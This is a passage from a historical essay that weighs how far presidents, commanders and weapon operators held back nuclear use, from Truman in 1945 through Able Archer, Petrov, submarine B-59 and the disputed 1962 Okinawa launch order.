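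Two other documents support the same conclusion. A sample announcement that officials gave Truman before the attacks named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target, according to the *Publishers Weekly* review of *The Most Awful Responsibility*. The review also notes that Stimson never recorded telling Truman that civilians would be killed. Truman called Hiroshima a military base when he announced its bombing. Most historians have taken this as propaganda, but Wellerstein thinks Truman probably believed it.

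On 8 August Stimson briefed Truman on the scale of the destruction, and Truman spoke of the "terrible responsibility" he bore. Wellerstein thinks Truman first learned that day that Hiroshima was a city, and that the Nagasaki mission was already under way by then.

Wellerstein also argues that Truman had no warning of the Nagasaki attack. On 24 July Stimson had shown him a telegram from Harrison that scheduled the first bomb "of tested type" for about 6 August and the second for about 24 August. The tested type was the plutonium bomb. The telegram omitted the uranium bomb, which needed no test and would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb. Anyone who relied on this schedule would have expected one bomb and then a gap of about 18 days.

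Finally, Truman may never have seen the strike order. In *Q&A* (Thomas, 2026), an interview for the American Institute of Physics, Wellerstein said he had found no evidence from the time that Truman saw it, and that Stimson and Marshall would not necessarily have thought Truman needed to. *1945 07 24 Stimson diary* (1945) is consistent with this. It continues into the 25th, the day Stimson approved the order, and describes him meeting Stalin and flying to Munich but no conversation with Truman.

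If Wellerstein is right, Truman misunderstood the atomic attacks when he allowed them, and he stopped them within two days of learning what they were. The halt on 10 August would then have been his first informed decision about using the bomb.

### How much of this the evidence supports

Truman may well not have realised how quickly the second atomic attack would follow the first, which would be enough to explain why he did nothing between 6 and 9 August. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, a review by a historian of the early atomic age, goes further in summarising the claim and says that Truman probably did not understand that the United States would drop any more bombs. That cannot be right, because the telegram of 24 July also promised perhaps three bombs in September and seven or more in December. Stimson recorded that Truman was "highly delighted" with the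 telegram, and after Hiroshima Truman publicly threatened Japan with more atomic attacks.

Other historians read the journal entry about a "purely military" target differently. Burr reports that Barton Bernstein and Richard Frank, among others, think Truman either failed to grasp the power of the weapon or deceived himself about the targets. Bernstein thinks the remark about "all those kids" shows Truman belatedly recognizing that the bomb had killed civilians on a huge scale. Bernstein and Wellerstein agree that Truman understood this late, but differ over whether he had been misinformed or had avoided thinking about it.

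Some evidence suggests that Truman deceived himself. On 6 June Stimson gave him the recommendations of the Interim Committee, which had settled on a war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses" as the target. No record shows whether Stimson repeated that phrase, but if he did, Truman had heard seven weeks before his journal entry that families would be living around the target. Truman also wrote in the journal that he could not drop "this terrible bomb" on Kyoto or Tokyo, so he had some idea of what it would do to a city.

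A draft speech from December 1945 seems to contradict Wellerstein more directly, but it is better evidence of how Truman felt that month than of what he knew in July. He wrote it for the Gridiron Club, a society of Washington journalists. In it he said he had thought about "blotting out women and children and non-combatants" but had judged that a quarter of a million young Americans were worth "a couple of Japanese cities". Taken literally, this means that he knew non-combatants would die and went ahead. But Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, points out that Truman claimed a larger part in the decision than the records support, and that his casualty figure was far above the 31,000 or so that Marshall had estimated in June.

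Malloy's research suggests that the misunderstanding began below Truman, and that the target sounded more military each time someone described it to a superior. Groves had apparently let Stimson go on believing that the target was a war plant, which Stimson also wanted to believe. Stimson then talked to Truman, who wrote that the target was soldiers and sailors.

Historians cannot tell from the surviving papers whether Truman saw the strike order. Malloy thinks Stimson or others "almost certainly discussed" it with him. Stimson's diary has only a few lines about the bomb from his talk with Truman on the 24th, so they could easily have said things he did not write down. Wellerstein accepts that the record has such gaps. He told Thomas that historians have often filled them with whatever would make sense in retrospect, but that he does not expect a final answer either.

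Reviewers have mostly accepted the argument. Lauder, a former CIA official, finds the case about the target list strong in his review, *The Burden of the Bomb*. He compares Truman's assent to what the political scientist Warner Schilling called deciding "without actually choosing", in which a president takes the smallest possible step and the bureaucracy's momentum determines what follows. Ross calls this part of the book its most original and provocative, but thinks the chapters on 1945 to 1950 move too fast.

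Truman probably did believe that Hiroshima was a mainly military target, whether through bad briefing, wishful thinking, or both. Either explanation counts against relying on political leaders alone for restraint. He had the final say over the bomb for more than three months before Hiroshima, and in that time he did nothing to restrain its use except agree with Stimson to spare Kyoto.

### Four days in August

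Preparations for another attack continued after the halt. On 13 August General John Hull, a senior planner for the Pacific war, telephoned Colonel L. E. Seeman, one of Groves's officers, about how to use the next bombs. Hull wondered whether they should choose targets that would help an invasion, instead of aiming at "industry, morale, psychology". Seeman agreed that this would be "nearer the tactical use", and they talked about supporting beach landings. Neither man was disobeying President Truman, who had kept the decision to drop a bomb for himself but had not told anyone to stop planning.

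Truman had not ruled out a third bomb either. Around midday on 14 August, with no reply yet from Tokyo, he met John Balfour, a British diplomat. According to Balfour's telegram to London, Truman told him "sadly" that he saw "no alternative" to an atomic attack on Tokyo. *Unredacted* notes that no bomb would be available for about another week, which Truman may not have known, and that American incendiary raids had already destroyed the centre of Tokyo. News of the surrender arrived a few hours later.

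Truman's remark to the diplomat shows that his horror at the killing had limits. He had wanted Japan's offer of 10 August to end the war, and when it seemed to be failing he was prepared to do what he had called too horrible four days earlier. But the remark was not an order, and he might have changed his mind again during the week he would have had to wait.

### Keeping the bomb from the military

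Truman's behaviour after the war is better evidence for the claim that leaders held back. In 1947 he gave all the atomic bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency. The military wanted them back, and the dispute came to a head in 1948, soon after the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin (Wellerstein 2025, an excerpt from the book).

In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, pointed out to the National Security Council that the government had no firm policy on whether it would use the atomic bomb or who would decide. He suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might make that decision themselves.

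On 21 July James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, asked Truman to hand over the whole stockpile. He argued that divided control could lead to "mistake, confusion, and failure to act" in a surprise attack, and that the people who would use a weapon needed to handle it beforehand. He added that the military could spread the bombs out so they would be ready sooner, and that its experience with them would help the designers. The Joint Chiefs and all three service secretaries supported him. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, replied that the real question was civilian control, and that Truman had thought about it more than anyone alive.

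Truman told the meeting, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He said it was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people", and that they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Royall complained that it made no sense to spend 98 percent of the money for atomic energy on weapons if nobody was going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused Forrestal's request.

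This account comes from the diary of Lilienthal, who was on the winning side. But Truman had said similar things to him in private that spring, and the decision is not in doubt. Unlike in July 1945, Truman knew exactly what the bomb did, the military had to ask him for it, and he refused.

Truman's refusal made any future nuclear attack slower but did not rule one out. The president would first have to release the bombs, and the AEC would have to hand them over. No one at the meeting had proposed an attack, so the refusal did not stop one. That September Truman tacitly approved NSC-30, the policy paper that reserved the decision on nuclear use to the president. It also warned against giving the Soviets "the slightest reason" to think that the United States might not use the bomb. A few days later Truman told military leaders he prayed he would never have to make the decision to use it, but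 that nobody should doubt he would if necessary.

### Korea

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, put more pressure on this arrangement. That November, after China had entered the war, Truman told reporters that use of the bomb had always been under active consideration. This is hard to reconcile with Wellerstein's claim that he kept it "off the table", although Truman may have been trying not to rule anything out in public. He never ordered the use of the bomb, even when US forces were retreating.

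In April 1951 Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who had publicly challenged his policy and wanted to widen the war. At about the same time, Truman let the military have a small number of atomic bombs. According to Ross, Wellerstein sees the two decisions as an unspoken bargain: Truman gave the Joint Chiefs some of the custody they had wanted for years in return for their support against a very popular general. This is an inference from the timing and the politics, since an unspoken bargain leaves little trace in the archives. The transfer ended full civilian custody, but Truman still had sole authority to order the bombs' use.

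The Korean War is the strongest evidence from Truman's presidency that political leaders held back. The United States was losing ground to an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Truman still did not use them. Wellerstein concludes that Truman may have been "the most important anti-nuclear president of the twentieth century". But Truman also approved the hydrogen bomb and began the great expansion of the US arsenal, which left his successors with far more dangerous choices. Ross thinks Wellerstein's book needed to trace Truman's influence on those later presidents more explicitly, and without that it is hard to say how much of the restraint after 1953 was due to Truman.

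### Kennedy and Khrushchev

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known example of leaders choosing not to fight. John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on the first day he leaned towards bombing them. The Joint Chiefs urged him to attack, but he had almost a week before he needed to announce anything, and by the end he had chosen a naval blockade. On 27 October a Soviet missile brought down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy held back the air strike that his advisers had planned for such a case, and that evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

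Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had caused the crisis by sending the missiles. He then turned back ships carrying more of them and ordered his commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission from Moscow. Fidel Castro urged him to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev rejected the idea and on 28 October agreed to remove the missiles.

Both men had the power to go to war and turned down advice that would have made it more likely. Kennedy's caution probably mattered even more than he realised. Unknown to him, Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, so the attack his generals wanted could have led to a nuclear battle that nobody in Washington expected.

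### What a leader needs in order to hold back

Leaders have held back most convincingly when they knew what the weapon would do and had time to think, and when nothing could go ahead without their decision. Truman had plenty of time at Potsdam in July 1945, but he did not know what the weapon would do, because he had a false picture of the target and nobody who knew better corrected him.

Kennedy had days to decide, and if he had had to choose on 16 October 1962, he might well have chosen the air strike. A president who wants to respond before incoming missiles land would have only minutes. The 1962 crisis is therefore weak evidence of how well leaders would do under missile attack, even though that is the situation people most often imagine.

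A leader also has to be asked for a decision in order to hold back. In late July 1945, in a cable that the Truman Library lists as the *Stimson Memorandum to Truman*, Stimson warned the president that Groves's schedule was moving so fast that they needed a press statement from him by 1 August. Nobody asked him whether the attack should go ahead, or whether a second should follow the first.

Truman responded by requiring the president's approval for any further use of the bomb. Lauder quotes Wellerstein's conclusion that Truman wanted this power to make sure the weapons "were not used again". But the rule works only if the president wants to hold back. Every later president inherited the same power, and if one of them wanted to use the bomb, any restraint would have to come from the officers who received the order.

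## The case that commanders held back

Senior officers are well placed to hold back. They know roughly what their political leaders want and what their forces are doing, and they make many decisions that no president hears about, such as when to put aircraft on alert. A commander who thinks a situation is getting out of control can wait, ask for more information or leave the alert level alone without disobeying. Spaatz and Marshall had some of that discretion in 1945 and let the bombings go ahead, so the case for commanders depends on later episodes. The strongest example is from West Germany in November 1983, when American officers learned that Soviet crews across the border were arming their aircraft and decided not to respond.

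### Able Archer

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, NATO tried out new release procedures in 1983. It also moved its forces on paper from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert, whereas in earlier years they had been at general alert throughout. Relations with Moscow were already very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and new American missiles were due in West Germany within weeks.

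Leonard Perroots was head of intelligence for the US air forces in Europe. Much of the public evidence about the decision comes from *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), a memo he wrote five years later, as he was retiring. He recalls that on the morning of 5 November he read a report from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

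One squadron had also asked to fly without its jamming pods, which protect aircraft from enemy radar, because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that the crews were loading the weapons they would carry in a war, which they had never loaded before. His memo doesn't make clear whether he knew this when he gave his advice.

Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether they should raise the real alert level of American forces, as opposed to the simulated one. Perroots said they should keep watching, since there was "insufficient evidence" to raise it. Minter left the alert level unchanged, and by 11 November the Soviet alert was apparently over.

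Minter decided to hold back, and Perroots gave him the reason to do so. The CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*, an undated reply to the memo, notes that Minter had "discretionary authority" to put his force on higher alert. Nobody in the White House seems to have taken part in the decision. Robert McFarlane, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, told the advisory board he could not remember hearing about the exercise, and the president's daily intelligence briefings did not mention it.

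Perroots wrote that if he had known in November what he learned later, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given". On 2 December another National Security Agency report revealed that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had also gone on alert, and that its measures "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He also learned that Soviet air units facing central Europe had secretly stopped flying. Western intelligence had missed this for a week, partly because a Soviet holiday offered an innocent explanation.

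The official reviews also gave only cautious praise. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the officers "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance", and called the recommendation "fortuitous, if ill-informed". According to the CIA reply, Perroots believed he had made "a correct judgment, but for the wrong reasons", and worried that another officer in his position might recommend an alert. These assessments make it harder to credit the judgment of commanders. Minter and Perroots stayed calm because the Soviet alert looked like a routine reaction, and it looked routine partly because the most alarming report had not arrived. Faster intelligence might have made them more likely to escalate.

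### Whether an American alert would have mattered

Minter's decision mattered most if Soviet leaders seriously feared an attack, and the advisory board thought they did. It believed that helicopters had carried Soviet nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and that part of the Soviet military was preparing to strike first or retaliate in case NATO was using the exercise to hide a real attack. Perroots also saw a danger that a real American alert at that moment might have looked like the attack Moscow expected. According to the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, analysts there had predicted that a real Western attack would start from an alert stage called State Orange, which NATO had already reached in the exercise.

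Miles argues in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021) that there was no near miss. That piece and the fuller article *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) rely mainly on records and interviews from the Warsaw Pact side. East German intelligence knew the script of the exercise beforehand and reported that the simulated nuclear war did not reflect how NATO saw the international situation. A Soviet general recalled that his side listened every hour to NATO's channels for releasing nuclear weapons and expected to recognise a real order. Miles also agrees with a 1984 US intelligence estimate that Moscow would have alerted far more than a few air units if it had feared a strike.

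This is strong evidence that the Kremlin was not about to launch a war. It is weaker evidence about what might have happened among the air units in Germany and Poland, and Miles does not discuss the December report about preparations to use nuclear weapons. A Soviet General Staff article from February 1984, which the National Security Archive (2025) cites, complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for real aggression. The documents have also become harder to check. The State Department published Perroots's memo in an official history in 2021, then removed it and the CIA's reply when it reissued the volume.

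Minter probably reduced a risk that was already small. Even after an American alert, the Soviets would have had to misread it and then act on the mistake before anyone used a nuclear weapon. But Minter did more than most of the doubters of 1945, because he had the power to escalate, considered using it, and chose not to.

### Schlesinger in 1974

In 1983 no president was pressing Minter to escalate. Two other episodes concern officials who reportedly took precautions against their own president.

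Richard Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974 over the Watergate scandal. Two weeks later, newspapers reported that James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, had told the Joint Chiefs to inform him immediately of any order from the White House and to do nothing without his approval. Schlesinger had started the story himself at a press lunch, according to *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official history. He later recalled instructing that if any White House order "came in other than through me", it should go to him and no one should act on it. Schlesinger was a civilian, so this is partly a case of one political leader guarding against another, but he relied on generals to carry out the instruction.

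The evidence for Schlesinger's story is mostly his own memory. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* reports that no document corroborates the story and dismisses it as untrue. The messages sent to commanders that week asked for vigilance and promised loyalty to the new president, Gerald Ford. Blaine Taylor, a writer on military history, treats General George Brown, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as confirming Schlesinger's account. But the passage he quotes from Brown describes the "normal process", which would stop a president from getting an order to the troops without the Pentagon's knowledge.

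Dismissing the story of Schlesinger's instruction outright goes too far, since a spoken instruction between two men need not leave a document. Elsewhere, the Department of Defense history gives Schlesinger too much credit when it says he ensured that Nixon gave the military no improper orders, because nobody has shown that Nixon meant to give any. Retellings often add that the instruction covered nuclear weapons, but Schlesinger's quoted words do not mention them.

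### Milley in 2021

General Mark Milley, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs under Donald Trump, reportedly had this precedent in mind. According to a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, summarised in The Japan Times (2021), Milley told senior officers in the last days of Trump's presidency to consult him before acting on any order to attack, with nuclear weapons or without. He asked each of them to agree aloud and reportedly considered their agreement "an oath".

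More of this is on record than in 1974, because Milley testified to the Senate that September, though the story of the oath still depends on the book. He confirmed that Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had called him about Trump's control of nuclear weapons, and that he had then held a meeting on 8 January, two days after rioters stormed the Capitol. He described the meeting as a refresher on existing procedures and denied trying to insert himself into the chain of command. He also confirmed that he had called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and on 8 January to assure him that the United States was not about to attack, which intelligence had suggested the Chinese feared. Milley said that civilian officials at the Pentagon knew of the calls, but Christopher Miller, the acting Secretary of Defense in January, said he had not authorised the January call.

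The difference between the two versions of the meeting is important. Officers would normally include Milley, as Chairman, in the discussion of a launch order. But if they had refused to pass on a valid order until he agreed to it, he would have had a veto that the law does not give the Chairman.

No improper order came in 1974 or 2021, so neither man stopped a use of force. At most they prepared to.

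### The constitutional objection

Americans elect the president and can remove one through Congress, but they do not elect generals. An officer who privately decides which presidential orders need his consent takes a power that nobody gave him, and he may be wrong about the president's state of mind. Another officer could use the same power to obstruct a president who is trying to stop a war.

Ford was furious with Schlesinger for suggesting that commanders might take part in illegal action, and wrote that this was "to stab our armed forces in the back". Several officers felt the same. According to the History News Network article, General Bruce Palmer, who ran a major command in 1974, said that "civilian supremacy was bred into me" and that he found Schlesinger's message to commanders insulting.

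Some of what the two men reportedly did can reasonably be defended. Officers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, which they cannot meet without asking questions. Checking that an order came through the proper channel also protects the president's authority as well as limiting it. Schlesinger's instruction, as he described it, mostly fits this defence, because orders to the forces normally passed through the Secretary of Defense. The defence would not cover a secret promise to wait for the Chairman's consent. Congress could provide the same safeguard by requiring a second person to approve a nuclear strike, rather than relying on a general to invent it.

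### Commanders who pressed for more

Some commanders wanted to go further than their political leaders. On 9 December 1950, with Chinese troops driving his army south, General Douglas MacArthur asked for discretion to use atomic bombs in Korea. On 24 December he sent Washington a list of targets that required 34 bombs. He seems to have sent it in reply to a question from Army planners, so it was at least partly contingency planning. In 1960 MacArthur denied that his headquarters had ever discussed atomic bombing with Washington. But in a 1954 interview, published after his death, he said he would have dropped 30 to 50 atomic bombs.

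Truman never gave MacArthur that discretion, and other generals held him back too. In April 1951 the Joint Chiefs drafted an order that would have let him bomb air bases in China if the enemy launched a major air attack from them. They did not send it, because they feared he would act on it too soon.

On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba fired without waiting for permission on an American U-2 spy plane that their radars had tracked across the island. General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander, had told Moscow that he would use his air defences if the Americans attacked, but a single reconnaissance plane was not an attack. His staff could not reach him. Soviet officers later recalled that two of his deputies, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, gave the order to fire because the plane was about to leave with photographs of Soviet positions. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, sent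 a mild rebuke for acting hastily. The missile was conventional, but the two generals had left Kennedy to limit the damage by not retaliating.

### Permission in advance

Both superpowers also gave commanders some authority over nuclear weapons in advance. Eisenhower signed a general authorization in May 1957, and instructions in 1959 spelled out the details. Together they gave this authority to the heads of major commands, including those for Europe, the Atlantic, the Pacific and the strategic bombers. If there was no time to get a decision from the president or a successor, these commanders could use nuclear weapons to defend the United States from attack, to retaliate after a nuclear strike on it, or to respond to a major assault on American forces abroad or at sea.

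Eisenhower delegated the authority because a surprise attack might kill the president or cut communications before anyone could give an order, and the forces might then be destroyed on the ground. The instructions called the authority an emergency measure and warned against assuming it by accident or on false information. Eisenhower worried that someone further down the chain might do something foolish.

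The practice continued after he left office. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Ford's first day as president records that he sent Schlesinger a memorandum putting into effect "certain instructions" for the expenditure of nuclear weapons. The title of the 1959 document uses the same phrase, so Ford was probably renewing some form of predelegation. Nixon had left office that same day, and Schlesinger was supposedly worried at the time about a president having too much control over the forces.

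No commander ever used this authority, but that is poor evidence of restraint, because the attacks that would have triggered it never came.

Pliyev's authority in Cuba was less formal and did not last as long. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the Soviet deployment, said in 1992 that Khrushchev had told Pliyev he could use short-range nuclear weapons against an American landing if he lost contact with Moscow. This account rests on Gribkov's memory. The General Staff drafted a written version in September 1962, but Malinovsky did not sign it. On 22 October, the day Kennedy announced the blockade, Moscow ordered Pliyev to prepare to fight off an invasion without using his nuclear warheads. On 27 October, it forbade him to use them without its approval.

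Khrushchev took the authority back as the danger grew, while the American instructions stayed in force throughout the crisis. His ban depended on Pliyev obeying it, because the nearly one hundred short-range warheads in Cuba apparently had no electronic locks. It also did not cover the submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo under separate naval orders.

### Discretion and its limits

Minter and Grechko each saw a suspicious move by the other side and had to respond without guidance from his capital. Minter waited and Grechko fired, but Minter's situation was much easier. His country was at peace, he thought war unlikely, and he could hold back by leaving things as they were. Grechko expected an invasion at any time and had only minutes before the plane was gone. Commanders seem to restrain themselves best when they have time and doing nothing looks safe, and those conditions are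 least likely in the crises where restraint matters most.

Nuclear weapons were under tighter control. Truman refused MacArthur, Moscow overruled whatever it had told Pliyev, and Minter was deciding only about an alert. Nuclear weapons went unused in these cases more because superiors set limits than because the commanders were cautious. The commanders helped earlier, when their decisions about alerts and ambiguous reports may have spared a president a worse choice. No president has ordered the use of nuclear weapons since 1945, so it is unknown whether a senior officer would refuse such an order.

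## The case that operators held back

An operator at a sensor can see how the equipment is behaving, while headquarters may receive only the result, so the operator can be the first to notice a false warning. Even a president's order to use a weapon has no effect until the weapon's operator acts, so that operator can be the last person able to stop a mistaken order.

The aircrews of 1945 had this power and did not use it to stop an attack. The case that operators held back depends on later episodes, especially a Soviet officer's night shift in 1983 and a Soviet submarine's encounter with the US Navy in 1962.

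### Petrov's night

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the satellites that watched American missile fields. The system had formally entered service only nine months earlier. A computer analysed the satellite data to detect missile launches, though the crew could also look at the picture from the sensors.

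A siren went off and the word "launch" appeared on a red screen. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The computer then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. He thought the United States would start a war with a massive attack, not five missiles, and a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year. He knew the new system had flaws. The crew could not see any missiles in the picture, and radar operators told him they had detected none. He was also suspicious because the signal had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks, which seemed too good to be true.

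Petrov telephoned the command centre of the early-warning army, the next level up, and reported a false alarm. By his own account, he had decided within five minutes, largely on a guess (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*). He was sure only after 23 minutes without an explosion, and he later put the odds that night at 50-50.

Popular versions often leave out the phone call. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who call for a human in the loop imagine someone like Petrov, and writes that he chose not to alert his superiors. But Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds that the alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff, the military's central headquarters, so Petrov could not have kept it from his superiors and could only tell them that he thought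 it was wrong.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellite, a Montana missile base and the sun were in a straight line when the siren sounded. High clouds could have reflected enough infrared light to look like a rocket's exhaust.

### What stood between Petrov and a launch

The higher command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff could assess the alarm after Petrov's centre did. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, the duty officer would have set up a conference call, which probably had to include the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then have issued a "preliminary command", which would have opened the channels for sending a launch order without ordering a launch.

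According to Podvig, they would next have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Soviet planners had decided to ride out an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, partly because their radars could not give enough warning to do anything else. By the early 1980s they were preparing to fire back while an attack was under way, but a launch still required explosions first, and there would have been none on the night of Petrov's alarm.

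Podvig's account contradicts the BBC, which says Soviet retaliation would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had confirmed the attack. His account is more convincing because it explains how the order would have been given. He concedes that the surviving evidence is fragmentary and that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning alone. His confidence has varied. An article he co-wrote in 2000 called the incident "all but disastrous". In a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he was certain that someone higher up would have recognised the alarm as false, but by 2025 he thought this only likely.

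Officers higher up had caught such an error before. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing the system to a visiting party official, and did not tell his superiors. A simulated Chinese attack went out as a real alarm to every command centre up to the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody had begun the launch procedure.

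Petrov meets most of the test for restraint. He had the authority to confirm the alarm, good reasons to doubt it, and the nerve to report his doubts. But Soviet leaders probably wouldn't have launched their missiles even if he had confirmed it. He deserves admiration because he didn't know this, but we can't conclude that he prevented a war.

### Submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962 the Soviet submarine B-59 had a nuclear torpedo on board and no contact with Moscow. It was one of four diesel submarines, each with one nuclear torpedo, that had sailed for Cuba on 1 October. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull. Washington had told the Soviet Foreign Ministry that American ships would drop small explosive charges as a signal to surface, but the submarine commanders later said they never received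 this message.

American warships trapped B-59 in the Sargasso Sea and began dropping charges. An officer from one of the destroyers recalled that his crew resented having to use only practice charges, so they added hand grenades packed in toilet-roll tubes. Inside the submarine the batteries were almost flat, the temperature was above 45°C, and men were fainting from the heat and bad air.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, gave the best-known account of what happened next. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes about four hours of this before an especially strong explosion. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had been unable to reach the General Staff, and he lost his temper. He ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. "We will die, but we will sink them all", Orlov remembers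 him shouting. Savitsky then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, put the critical moment later, after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, which the National Security Archive recorded in 2012, aircraft and searchlights convinced Savitsky that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

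Arkhipov's only known public account, a 1997 talk translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, also places the danger on the surface. He describes an aircraft that dazzled everyone on the bridge with searchlights and then fired its cannon. Arkhipov said the captain, Savitsky, might have ordered a dive by instinct, and once underwater nobody would have asked whether the shots had been aimed at them or past them: "That is war." But Savitsky was too blinded to give any order, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing alongside. Arkhipov did not mention the nuclear torpedo or anything he did himself.

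These accounts conflict over where the crisis happened and whether the torpedo officer received an order. Two other crew members, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also gave accounts later. Peace News reads them as agreeing with Orlov that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while B-59 was still submerged, but the Archive cites them to support the version with the dive. Savitsky may have lost his temper twice, or the location of a single outburst may have changed over decades of retelling.

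No witness was ideally placed. Orlov was on board but did not see what happened on the conning tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine. Arkhipov was on the tower, but he was angry that the story had been published, which he thought was part of a plot to discredit the Soviet military. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 does not mention an incident on B-59. American deck logs confirm the pursuit and the surfacing, but could not include what Savitsky said to his officers.

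It is also unclear how close he came to firing. Preparing the warhead took time, and The National Interest's *En Route to Cuba, a Russian Submarine Almost Destroyed the World* notes that some people see the order as a brief loss of temper that he would not have carried out. Peace News reports that the two other senior officers had to consent, which would have given Arkhipov a veto, but the oral instructions, as the Archive describes them, include no such condition.

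Arkhipov probably helped calm the captain, Savitsky, since Orlov and Ketov both give him a part in it. But Orlov also credits Savitsky with controlling his own anger, and if Ketov is right, a blocked stairway helped as well. Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, went beyond what this testimony can support when he told reporters in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", a line quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

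B-59 is still better evidence than Petrov's alarm that operators held back, because nobody above the crew could have intervened. Khrushchev was cautious, but the crew could not hear from him. Their isolation also made the episode dangerous. The threat came from one exhausted operator, and it ended when he and the officers around him reconsidered.

### The disputed order on Okinawa

A third story, if true, would be the strongest evidence that operators held back. John Bordne, a former US airman, says that his crew on Okinawa received an order to launch nuclear missiles in the early hours of 28 October 1962. Ota (2015), in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, reported his account for the Japanese news agency Kyodo. Bordne says that all the codes matched, but when the crew read out the targets, only one of their four missiles was aimed at the Soviet Union, and they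 could not see why they should attack countries that had no part in the crisis. The alert level also seemed wrong, because a launch order should have come only at DEFCON 1, the highest of the five American alert levels, and Bordne believed they were at DEFCON 2.

The launch officer, Captain William Bassett, halted the procedure and telephoned for clarification. According to Aaron Tovish's *The Okinawa missiles of October* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015), the order had gone to crews controlling 32 missiles, and the major who had sent it then sent another to stand down. Behind the Black's *The Okinawa missiles of October* quotes the article as saying that a lieutenant whose targets were all in Russia rejected Bassett's authority and told his crew to go ahead, though Bordne had heard only one side of that phone call.

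Tovish interviewed Bordne for three hours, read a chapter of his unpublished memoir and exchanged more than 50 emails with him. He found Bordne truthful wherever he could check, but acknowledged that the story was not definitively confirmed. Kyodo found one other veteran who supported it but wanted to remain anonymous. Bassett had died in 2011.

George Mindling, who worked on the same type of missile in Germany and co-wrote a history of it, had heard the story years earlier and left it out of his book. *Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling 2025) reproduces his detailed response from 2016. He found no record that forces in the Pacific went to DEFCON 2, and the only command he found at that level was the Strategic Air Command, which did not control these missiles. He asked about the incident at a 2015 veterans' reunion attended by members of the Okinawa missile group, and nobody had heard of it.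 A launch officer who served on Okinawa in 1965 and 1966 told him that crews had no launch keys and did not know their targets. The claim about targets is especially damaging to Bordne's account, because the targets were what first made his crew suspicious.

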